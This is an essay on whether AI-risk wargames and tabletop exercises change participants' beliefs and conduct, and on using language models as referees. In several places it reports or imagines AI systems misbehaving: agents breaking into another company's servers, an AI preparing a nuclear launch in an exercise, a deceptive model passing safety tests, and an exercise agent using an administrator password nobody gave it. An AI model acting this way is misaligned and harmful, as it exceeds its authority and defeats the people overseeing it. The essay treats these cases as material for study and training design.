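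The games differ in many ways that could explain the results. World Climate players argue face to face for hours, whereas people played the online game alone for about 20 minutes. A World Climate delegation can also improve its pledge and see the temperature fall, but every story in the online game ended badly whatever the player chose. Muradova and Beauvais suspect that hopelessness discouraged people from acting, though they didn't test this. In the French workshop, by contrast, most of the extra support for policies seemed to come from a stronger belief that the policies would work. An AI exercise that the humans lose whatever they try could leave an engineer very worried but no more inclined to act.

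Even when people do act, they may soon stop. *A climate action intervention increases four psychological motivators* reports that an educational programme increased collective action, but that the effect had faded by three months. The researchers recommend ongoing support, such as links to organisations that people can join. Engineers may likewise stop acting after an exercise if their company gives them no way to raise safety concerns.

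### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it more likely than did those who imagined a Ford victory. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) argues that people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind more easily.

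In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game but didn't change how many wins they predicted, so the effect is not universal. Asking students to also explain the imagined event made no difference in either experiment. A debrief in which players explain why their treaty collapsed may therefore not strengthen the bias, but there is no reason to think it would remove it.

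Later experiments support the main result. *Coming to Grips With the Past* cites several in which people who repeatedly simulated a possible future event came to think it more likely. Imagination also affected behaviour in one of these, a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, in which homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when offered it. But accepting an offer of cable is much easier than delaying a product or leaving a well-paid job.

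An AI exercise asks people to imagine a future for hours, so the events in it will probably seem more likely to them afterwards. They should raise their estimates only if the exercise gave them evidence. Suppose an engineer arrives thinking there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and leaves thinking it is 30%. The odds have gone from 1:9 to 3:7, which is nearly a fourfold increase. The session justifies that increase only if what happened in it was nearly four times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the designers would have set the same odds either way, the dice rolls are not evidence, and the engineer should still think 10%.

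If someone in the game explains why a deceptive model could pass every safety test, and an engineer can't find a flaw in the explanation, it is reasonable for the engineer to become more worried. The engineer could have found the same reason to worry by reading the argument.

### Nuclear war on television

The 1983 film *The Day After* is an example of fear's influence on a much larger scale. Overpeck (2012), in *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'*, reports that 62% of the television audience at that hour watched it. The film changed President Reagan's mind, but researchers found it harder to establish how it affected other viewers.

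In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. They asked how much nuclear war was on people's minds and, separately, whether people believed their own political actions could help to prevent it. They argue that reports of opinion polls had given a misleading impression of the film's impact.

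Another study also surveyed 316 students who had not seen the film. Viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became somewhat more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Most similar studies didn't find this pattern. One possible explanation is that the publicity made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, which would make them a poor control group. A company that sent half of a team to an AI exercise and used the other half as a control group would have the same problem by the next day, because participants would talk to their colleagues about it.

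### Fifty seconds to stop a launch

Red Horizon, a crisis exercise for senior people in government, the armed forces and industry, produced a more personal fear. Up to 70 participants play the United States, China, Russia and NATO, while dozens of specialists run the communications and combat systems. According to *Race Against the AI*, an essay from Harvard's Davis Center for Russian and Eurasian Studies, a software crash in the 2018 exercise put an AI program in charge of the American side.

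The program's goal was to win, so it prepared to fire the whole American nuclear arsenal at Russia and China. The US team saw a clock counting down from 50 seconds. Nobody could recall a missile after launch, so the specialist at the computer cancelled the weapons by hand across the simulated world and finished with about five seconds left. Will Weinfield, a participant, called it "terrifying" and said the players hadn't thought something like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, was possible before they arrived.

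His testimony is good evidence that he was frightened and surprised, but it doesn't show how likely he thought such a failure was a month later, whether his teammates agreed, or whether anyone went back to work and checked who could override an automated system. The essay also ends by inviting readers to sign up for the 2021 exercise, so it was unlikely to quote a participant who had been bored.

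The organisers could have learned more by asking all four teams the same questions about AI six months later. The other three teams spent the same day negotiating and heard nothing about the launch until the debrief, so comparing their answers with the fourth team's would have given at least a rough idea of what the scare added to an ordinary exercise.

### Lessons nobody meant to teach

People who change their behaviour may have learned the wrong thing. Because of how the games work, they could teach players the lessons below, but how many players learn them is unknown.

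Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that AI has no predetermined path, and that good outcomes in their games almost always required coordination. But a founder who plays once will probably remember the treaty that failed, and could conclude that racing is inevitable. That memory can change a decision by lowering the founder's estimate of the chance that a rival will pause. Suppose two companies each gain 10 if both pause and 4 if both race. A company that pauses alone gains nothing, and one that races alone gains 7. If *p* is the chance that the rival will pause, pausing is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Pausing is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57%.

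A founder who arrives thinking there is a 65% chance that a rival will also pause should pause. If broken promises in an afternoon's game lower that estimate to 45%, the same founder should race, although nothing about the real rival has changed. If the rival's founder played too and became just as pessimistic, both could end up racing because each expected the other to. The lower estimate might also be more accurate, but the founder can't learn that from a single game.

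Founders are also used to competing, so a game with a winner may confirm that the aim is to win. In World Climate, all the delegations share a target and meet or miss it together. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to believe that good outcomes depend on an agreement that protects the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic governments. This is nearly the opposite of winning, and a player who spends the last round trying to finish first may not notice that such an agreement matters.

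Engineers who spend four hours watching presidents negotiate could conclude that only heads of state matter. The French workshop produced a small shift that organisers should take as a warning. Students rated whether each group was doing enough about climate change on an 11-point scale. After the workshop, their ratings of the government rose by about 0.2 and their ratings of individuals fell by about 0.35, though they still rated the government lower than individuals. Making government decisions may have made students more forgiving of the government, and playing a regulator or chief executive could have a similar effect on engineers. That might be fair, or it might make them slower to object when their own chief executive cuts a safety test.

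Red Horizon's crisis began with a crash, a program that took over automatically, and a badly chosen goal, all of which engineers make decisions about. But players remember the missiles and the invasion of Taiwan, so technical people can take the comfortable but wrong lesson that the danger lies far from their own work. A developer who left the exercise worried about nuclear war, but never asked what their own software does when it restarts, would have overlooked a risk they could reduce themselves.

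### Careers, company policies and products

It is an open question whether an AI exercise has ever led an engineer to change jobs or a company to change a policy or product. The usual records can't answer it. After a game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator could fill in a form about the group, the format, the story and how far 11 themes, such as espionage and competition for talent, had come up. The form doesn't cover the players' later work. The facilitators' reports of changed beliefs also come from around the time of play.

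The facilitators, who have sat through more of these games than almost anybody, do report a change in their own conduct. When AI products began to improve very quickly, they found that years of simulating fast progress had not prepared their gut reactions. They could still reason their way to a new view of where AI stood, and they changed the direction of their work accordingly. But real progress in AI prompted the change, and they were already working on AI risk.

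Crediting an exercise for a company's decision would be even harder. Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic have played the AI Futures Project's exercise, and both companies paused some training in 2026, but the break-ins by the companies' own agents explain the pauses well enough without the exercise.

A lack of published cases wouldn't prove that the exercises have no effect. A founder who, after an exercise, gives someone the authority to stop a release has no particular reason to announce it, and may not remember six months later where the idea came from.

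### What a six-month follow-up should record

Organisers could learn much more by contacting players again after six months. Most games of Intelligence Rising were for existing groups, so finding the players should be fairly easy. A useful follow-up would record:

- **Concern.** Players answer the same questions before the exercise, straight after it and six months later, including whether they feel able to do anything about the danger.
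- **Judgement.** Players give probabilities for events that will have happened or not within six months, such as whether an agent at their company will use credentials that nobody gave it.
- **Conduct.** Organisers collect dated evidence of job changes, new incident plans, shutdown tests, delayed releases and money or staff moved to safety work. They also record changes in the other direction, such as a decision to speed up.
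- **Unintended lessons.** Players say whether they think a race is avoidable, who could slow it, and which part of their own work could contribute to a disaster.

Scoring the forecasts would separate better judgement from greater worry. A standard score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose an engineer raises a forecast from 20% to 60% after a game. The score improves from 0.64 to 0.16 if the event happens and worsens from 0.04 to 0.36 if it doesn't, though the engineer is equally worried in both cases. A good score on one forecast could be luck, so each player would need to make perhaps 20. Good scores wouldn't prove that somebody can judge the chance of a catastrophe, but bad ones would be a reason to doubt it.

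To measure conduct, organisers should use records wherever they can. In *Discovering the psychological building blocks underlying climate action*, a researcher compared the names on video calls with the list of participants to see who came to climate activism events. So few did that the researchers used their interviews to ask what had held people back. A questionnaire about intentions could easily have made the same group look committed. Records also help with people who don't reply, because organisers can still see a job change or a published company policy.

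The follow-up needs a comparison group as well. If more people apply than can play, organisers could draw lots and have the rest wait six months for their turn. Inside a company, they should draw lots between whole teams or offices, so that players don't discuss the game every day with the people they are being compared with.

People can write an incident plan within six months, but they may need longer to change a product or a career. *Implementing and Evaluating a Stakeholder-Driven Community Diffusion–Informed Early Childhood Intervention* describes a project against childhood obesity in Ohio. Its researchers waited 14 months after a committee's last meeting to ask what people had done, because some actions take that long to start. Organisers of AI exercises could ask players after six months what they have begun, and after 14 months what they have finished.

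## Whether better design, or an AI as referee, can reduce the distortions

Finding out what players finished after 14 months comes too late to fix the exercise. But many of the distortions come from choices organisers make before it starts, and most of those are easy to change.

### What to write down

The easiest remedy is a page that lists what the designers decided in advance (how fast AI improves, who gets a seat, what odds the dice represent) and which of these assumptions they doubt. It should make players less likely to mistake an assumption for a finding. Nobody seems to have tested this with an AI exercise, so the case for it is mostly common sense.

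During play, the referee can record the major assumptions behind each ruling. Epstein (2026) recalls in *Thumb on the scale* that Weuve and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for undocumented hand waving. A note like "assumed the company could hide this for a year" takes seconds to write, and a sceptic can dispute it in the debrief without stopping the game.

Players can also write down private forecasts before and after play, to counter the tendency to find an event more likely after imagining it. If a player's estimate of a war over Taiwan rises from 10% to 30%, they should explain on the form what they learned that justifies the change. "It happened in our game" is a poor answer, and the group can discuss why. Carroll's experiments give reason to expect this problem, but there is no evidence that recording forecasts corrects it.

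Running the game from two different starting points makes a single ending less persuasive. An organiser with 24 players can split them between two rooms and tell one room that the main rival has already paused. If that room signs a treaty and the other room races, the difference could be luck, but the players will see that a race was not the only possible ending. Hiding the number of rounds takes no extra effort and keeps players from knowing which turn is the last. Knowing this may explain why no team in Intelligence Rising waited.

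### Rules and second referees

The most detailed evidence on adjudication comes from Epstein's experiment with language models as referees. Epstein used 378 moves from nine scripted games about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. In these games, a player states a move's chance of success and lists its pros and cons. The referee then sets a target and a bonus or penalty, and a roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the move succeeds. Epstein kept every die roll fixed and changed only the referee.

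Suppose a player claims a 60% chance and the die shows 10. The written rule turns 60% into a target of 9 and adds 2 to the roll, so the move succeeds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same move, set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the move failed.

Epstein also had two models rule on the same moves again. They changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when they could only adjust the result given by the written rule, and 14% to 16% when they ruled freely. With 42 moves per game, that is one to three outcomes per game compared with about six. Replacing a referee that ruled freely with another company's model changed only slightly more outcomes than running the same model twice.

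A written rule makes rulings consistent, but they can still be wrong. Players estimated their chances of success at 58.5% on average, and the rule's bonuses raised that to 74.3%. Just listing three more pros than cons adds up to 15 percentage points. Repeating the game would never reveal that the odds are too high, but anyone who reads the rule can see this and argue for a change.

A second referee should help with the facilitator's blind spots, though the evidence is thin. Epstein's panel, which took the median of four models' answers, changed 40 outcomes compared with the written rule but produced only eight more successful moves. An organiser who checked only how often moves succeeded would have thought the two methods agreed. The models' disagreement also did not show which rulings were fragile, and no model ever chose the option to answer "not sure".

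Epstein's most useful suggestion is to count how many rulings a conclusion depends on. The finding that a new generation of agents would resume its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings across the nine games, and its frequency changed every time a model refereed again. The finding that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings, and its frequency hardly changed. If a treaty collapsed because of one ruling, players should be very cautious about what they conclude from that.

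The experiment had no right answers, so it can't show which method is most accurate. It also had no human referees, so it can't show whether people contradict themselves more than models do. Epstein tested an exercise from the Long Game Project, the author's own organisation.

A group of people can use a method from the wargame designer Tom Mouat. Everyone writes down the odds of success privately, they all reveal their numbers together, and the group takes the median. If five engineers estimate a monitoring system's chance of catching a fault at 20%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 90%, the referee uses 40%, and the engineers with the lowest and highest estimates explain their reasoning. The facilitator's opinion becomes one vote among many. But if everyone shares a mistaken belief, the median will be mistaken too.

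### What the debrief can fix

Debriefing has much stronger evidence than any of these remedies. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, or about 25%, compared with control groups. The effect was similar for individuals and teams, and in simulated and real settings. Keiser and Arthur's (2021) later meta-analysis of 61 studies found an effect of 0.79 standard deviations.

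In the kind of discussion Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had in mind, participants take an active part, try to learn rather than assign blame, discuss specific events and draw on more than one source of information. A facilitator's ten-minute explanation of what the game was about does not fit that description.

Epstein describes a 2025 survey, which Epstein co-authored, that asked 16 experts about 40 features of crisis exercises over three rounds. The experts agreed that clear objectives, facilitation and debriefing were important, but did not call realism essential. The survey collected expert opinion and didn't measure what players learn.

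The debrief research also doesn't fit AI exercises perfectly, because players can check their memory of an AI race only against the facilitator's rulings, whereas a medical team can check its memory of an emergency against the patient's readings. A well-run debrief could therefore reinforce a false lesson. Debriefs should separate what players chose from what the referee decided, and someone other than the referee should lead the discussion.

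### An illustration for a twelve-person start-up

The following half-day exercise is an invented, untested example of how the remedies fit together. In it, a start-up has built an AI agent that pays invoices for small businesses. The company has four months' cash left and plans to release the agent on Monday.

Five people play the management, two play the first large customer, two play a rival start-up and one plays an investor. Another plays the agent, with a card saying that it will complete payments on time even if a safeguard is in the way. The twelfth person is the second referee and records every ruling. The facilitator comes from outside. Nobody plays their own job, so the real chief executive might play the customer.

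There are three half-hour rounds, but the players don't know the number. Each begins with an inject:

1. A log shows that in two of 400 test runs the agent used an administrator's password that nobody had given it. Management decides whether to release it to everyone, release it to one customer with a limit on payments, or wait. If they wait, they write down what result would end the delay.
2. The rival announces a launch for the same week, and the investor asks why the company isn't first. Management decides whether to change its plan and names one person who can stop the release without asking anybody.
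3. A supplier reports that £38,000 has gone to the wrong account, and nobody knows whether the cause is fraud, a bug or the agent's own choice. If the company released the agent, the payment was its own. If it waited, the payment came from the rival's product, which uses the same underlying model. Management decides whether to switch off every copy of its agent, including any in customer trials, which would delay 60 legitimate payments, and whom to warn.

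The group then replays the second round for half an hour. The only change is that the rival has announced a delay. The replay shows how much the release decision depended on what management believed about the rival.

The second referee leads an hour's debrief using the log, with these questions:

- What did each team know when it decided, and what did it hide?
- Which results came from a player's choice, and which from a ruling?
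- Which assumption would have to be wrong for management to decide differently?
- What happened in the game that couldn't happen at this company?
- What will somebody test by Friday?

Before and after the session, everyone privately estimates the chance that the real agent will use a password nobody gave it in its next 1,000 test runs, that staff can stop every running copy within ten minutes, and that the nearest rival will delay a launch over safety within six months. Each time, they also look for flaws in a short release plan. Half the group gets plan A before the session and plan B after it, and the other half does the reverse, in case one plan is easier.

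The company can check the shutdown estimate with a real test the same week. Suppose the exercise lowers participants' average confidence that they can shut the system down quickly from 80% to 50%. If the test then takes 40 minutes, the exercise moved their estimates in the right direction. If it takes four minutes, the exercise made them afraid of a problem they don't have. Twelve people are enough to test the off switch, but too few to show whether a lecture would have done better than the exercise.

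### How Snow Globe works

Snow Globe, the software that Hogan and Brennen used to play HAIWIRE automatically, lets either a language model or a person play any role in a text-based game. It has three kinds of participant. A "player" receives the record of the game so far, a description of its character and a question about what it does next. Players can have different records, so the game can include secrets. A "team" collects its members' answers, and its leader combines them into one. The "control" is the referee.

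The software adjudicates a round by sending the control everyone's plans and asking it to combine them into a cohesive narrative of the next month. Hogan and Brennen found that adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" to this request was enough to produce plausible outside events such as riots.

Both instructions contain assumptions. A cohesive story isn't necessarily the most probable outcome, and a referee told to always include surprises will create a more turbulent world than one that isn't. Players who see only the story can't tell that a three-word instruction caused the riot.

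The software makes it very easy to repeat a game. In one test, two fictional countries disputed a province, and Hogan and Brennen ran each combination of leaders 20 times. Armed conflict broke out in one game when both leaders wanted to avoid war no matter what, in four when one did, and in 14 when neither did. They warn against trusting the raw frequencies, but the effect of changing a leader was clear across the 60 games. A human group would need months to play that many.

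Running a game many times doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In their own games, AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states avoided war until the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The AI players then used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they treat the importance of that instruction as a hypothesis to test.

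### Playing alongside a model

The CIA and In-Q-Tel tried Snow Globe with people in April 2025. Six players worked on a response to an international crisis, with AI assistants that had characters such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Strategist (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025, *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*). Players used the assistants to learn the scenario, look up facts, compare options and draft recommendations. They rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and three quarters said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered.

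Apparently only four people answered, since three quarters of six isn't a whole number. All of them agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, the most experienced with AI, had explicitly asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. These results are encouraging about AI as an adviser, but they provide little evidence about AI as a referee and none about whether the players learned more than they would have without AI.

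The US Army War College has used AI models to help referee war games. In the three-day class game that War Room describes, students submitted written plans for a war over Taiwan. The faculty discussed the main results, and a model looked for points of conflict between the plans, recommended an outcome and drafted detailed reports. When the faculty gave it no criteria for judging, it chose its own, including how well each side balanced risk against decisiveness. Staff had to correct facts the model had invented. They also changed some outcomes to make students practise particular skills, such as recovering a disabled ship.

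Solo exercises run by an AI need no human facilitator. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* argues that conventional decision games suffer from too few instructors, too few scenarios and instructors' biases, all of which a model might ease. According to *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), a model can also interpret a learner's free-text explanation without a list of acceptable answers. An engineer could spend an hour questioning one assumption without holding up a group, then start again with a different one.

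*Skill Check* (2023) found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard felt very much like real game masters as long as players chose from the suggested actions, but struggled to improvise coherent new scenes. Models have since improved enormously, but a smoother story makes a questionable ruling harder to notice, especially for someone playing alone.

### Five ways it can go wrong

Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. The paper is about consequential decisions in government, but each of the five failure modes it names has a plausible counterpart in a class for engineers.

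| Failure mode | How it might appear in a class | Related evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision laundering | A founder justifies a release by saying that the AI's simulation went well | Snow Globe's results change with the leaders' descriptions |
| Adjudication opacity | Players can't find out why a shutdown failed | The AI in a 2026 NATO game report gave poor reasons for its moves |
| Role collapse | An aggressive rival starts behaving like a helpful diplomat | A small model in CIA tests often favoured negotiation, whatever its character |
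| Escalation through adjudication | The referee's story adds a war that no player chose | Snow Globe's referee has orders to add unexpected consequences |
| Failure of strategic imagination | The AI repeats history when the situation has changed | In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812 |

The NATO game tested a model as an opponent. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that in November 2025, 15 military representatives from 12 allied countries faced ChatGPT, playing Russia, in a dispute over an Arctic drilling platform. ChatGPT combined military, legal and economic pressure coherently over several turns. At one point, it invented a legal basis for Russia's presence, and the players had to debate how to challenge it.

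Experts on Russia found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a nuclear threat or a wildly disproportionate move, and it described what its moves would achieve without explaining why it chose them over the alternatives. Some of the caution came from the designers' instructions, which penalised escalation and included nothing about a leader's temper or pride.

The AI also made factual errors that the game master missed in a light check. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one, and the Latvian representative noticed. A start-up's game about AI regulation may include nobody who could catch a similar mistake. The model was already old when the report came out, so newer ones may make fewer errors, but players would also be less likely to look for them.

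Cohen makes a broader objection in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (2026). People come to a game with grudges, favourite colleagues and patchy memories, and these help it resemble real decisions. Cohen doubts that models will ever run an open-ended wargame as an expert does. "Ever" seems too strong, because designers can give an AI a grudge or hide part of the record from it, and Snow Globe's leaders behaved differently when their descriptions changed. But designers would have to know which of these quirks matter, and the Arctic game shows how easily they can leave them out.

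The greater loss for teaching may be in the debrief. A colleague who broke a treaty in the game can describe the temptation first-hand. An AI player can explain itself just as fluently, but League and Dawson warn that models sometimes misreport their reasoning. A solo player could learn that treaties fail in the software without learning much about why people break them.

### Does an AI referee remove bias or hide it?

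An AI referee can remove the effects of a facilitator's mood, fatigue and loyalty to friends. But the designer's bias moves into the instructions, the background documents and the choice of model, and the model may add biases of its own. Players are likely to find these biases harder to see than a human facilitator's opinions. A game about AI companies also has a conflict of interest if one company's model decides whether that company's safety plan works. Epstein's scripted players avoided this problem, but an ordinary game wouldn't.

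An AI referee with hidden instructions mostly hides bias. Publishing the instructions and keeping a full log can make bias easier to find, because organisers can give the same model the same move again, change one sentence, or try another model. They can't repeat a ruling this way with a human facilitator. If the same move gets a different ruling the second time, players should treat the ruling as random, although a consistent ruling may still be wrong.

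For now, it is probably best for players to estimate the odds before they see a model's ruling, because otherwise they may simply adjust the model's number. A person then decides, using the model's ruling as a second opinion, and writes down the reason. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which AI drafts rulings and a person decides.

### What each format costs

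For the start-up's 12 employees, the hours add up as follows, excluding preparation:

| Format | Participants' hours | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One 15-minute incident drill, in small groups | 3 | No time for bargaining or a proper debrief |
| One hour each with an AI game master | 12 | No colleagues to bargain with or question |
| A 90-minute group game | 18 | Usually a rushed debrief |
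| A half-day exercise | 48 | Hard to schedule and repeat |
| A three-day class game, at eight hours a day | 288 | Impractical for most companies |

Playing online removes the need for travel and a room but doesn't reduce these hours, and Intelligence Rising's facilitators found online players less engaged. It does make it easier to keep a record for the debrief, because negotiations and secret moves are written down. A team that works in one office has little other reason to play online.

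An AI referee saves little of the time people spend in the room. In a four-hour game with 12 players, the facilitator accounts for only four of the 52 person-hours, or about 8%. An AI referee helps more where skilled facilitators are scarce. The War College, for example, has to run its game for 400 students in 24 seminars. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that generative AI could open wargaming to people outside the institutions that can now afford it.

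A long session makes sense for practising negotiation, because people need time to make and break promises. For incident response, several shorter sessions are probably better, because games in Wouters and colleagues' analysis taught far more over several sessions than in one. The start-up could spread the 48 staff hours that a half-day takes over a few months, with one 90-minute game, two 15-minute drills and two hours for each employee with an AI game master, though nobody has compared the two plans.
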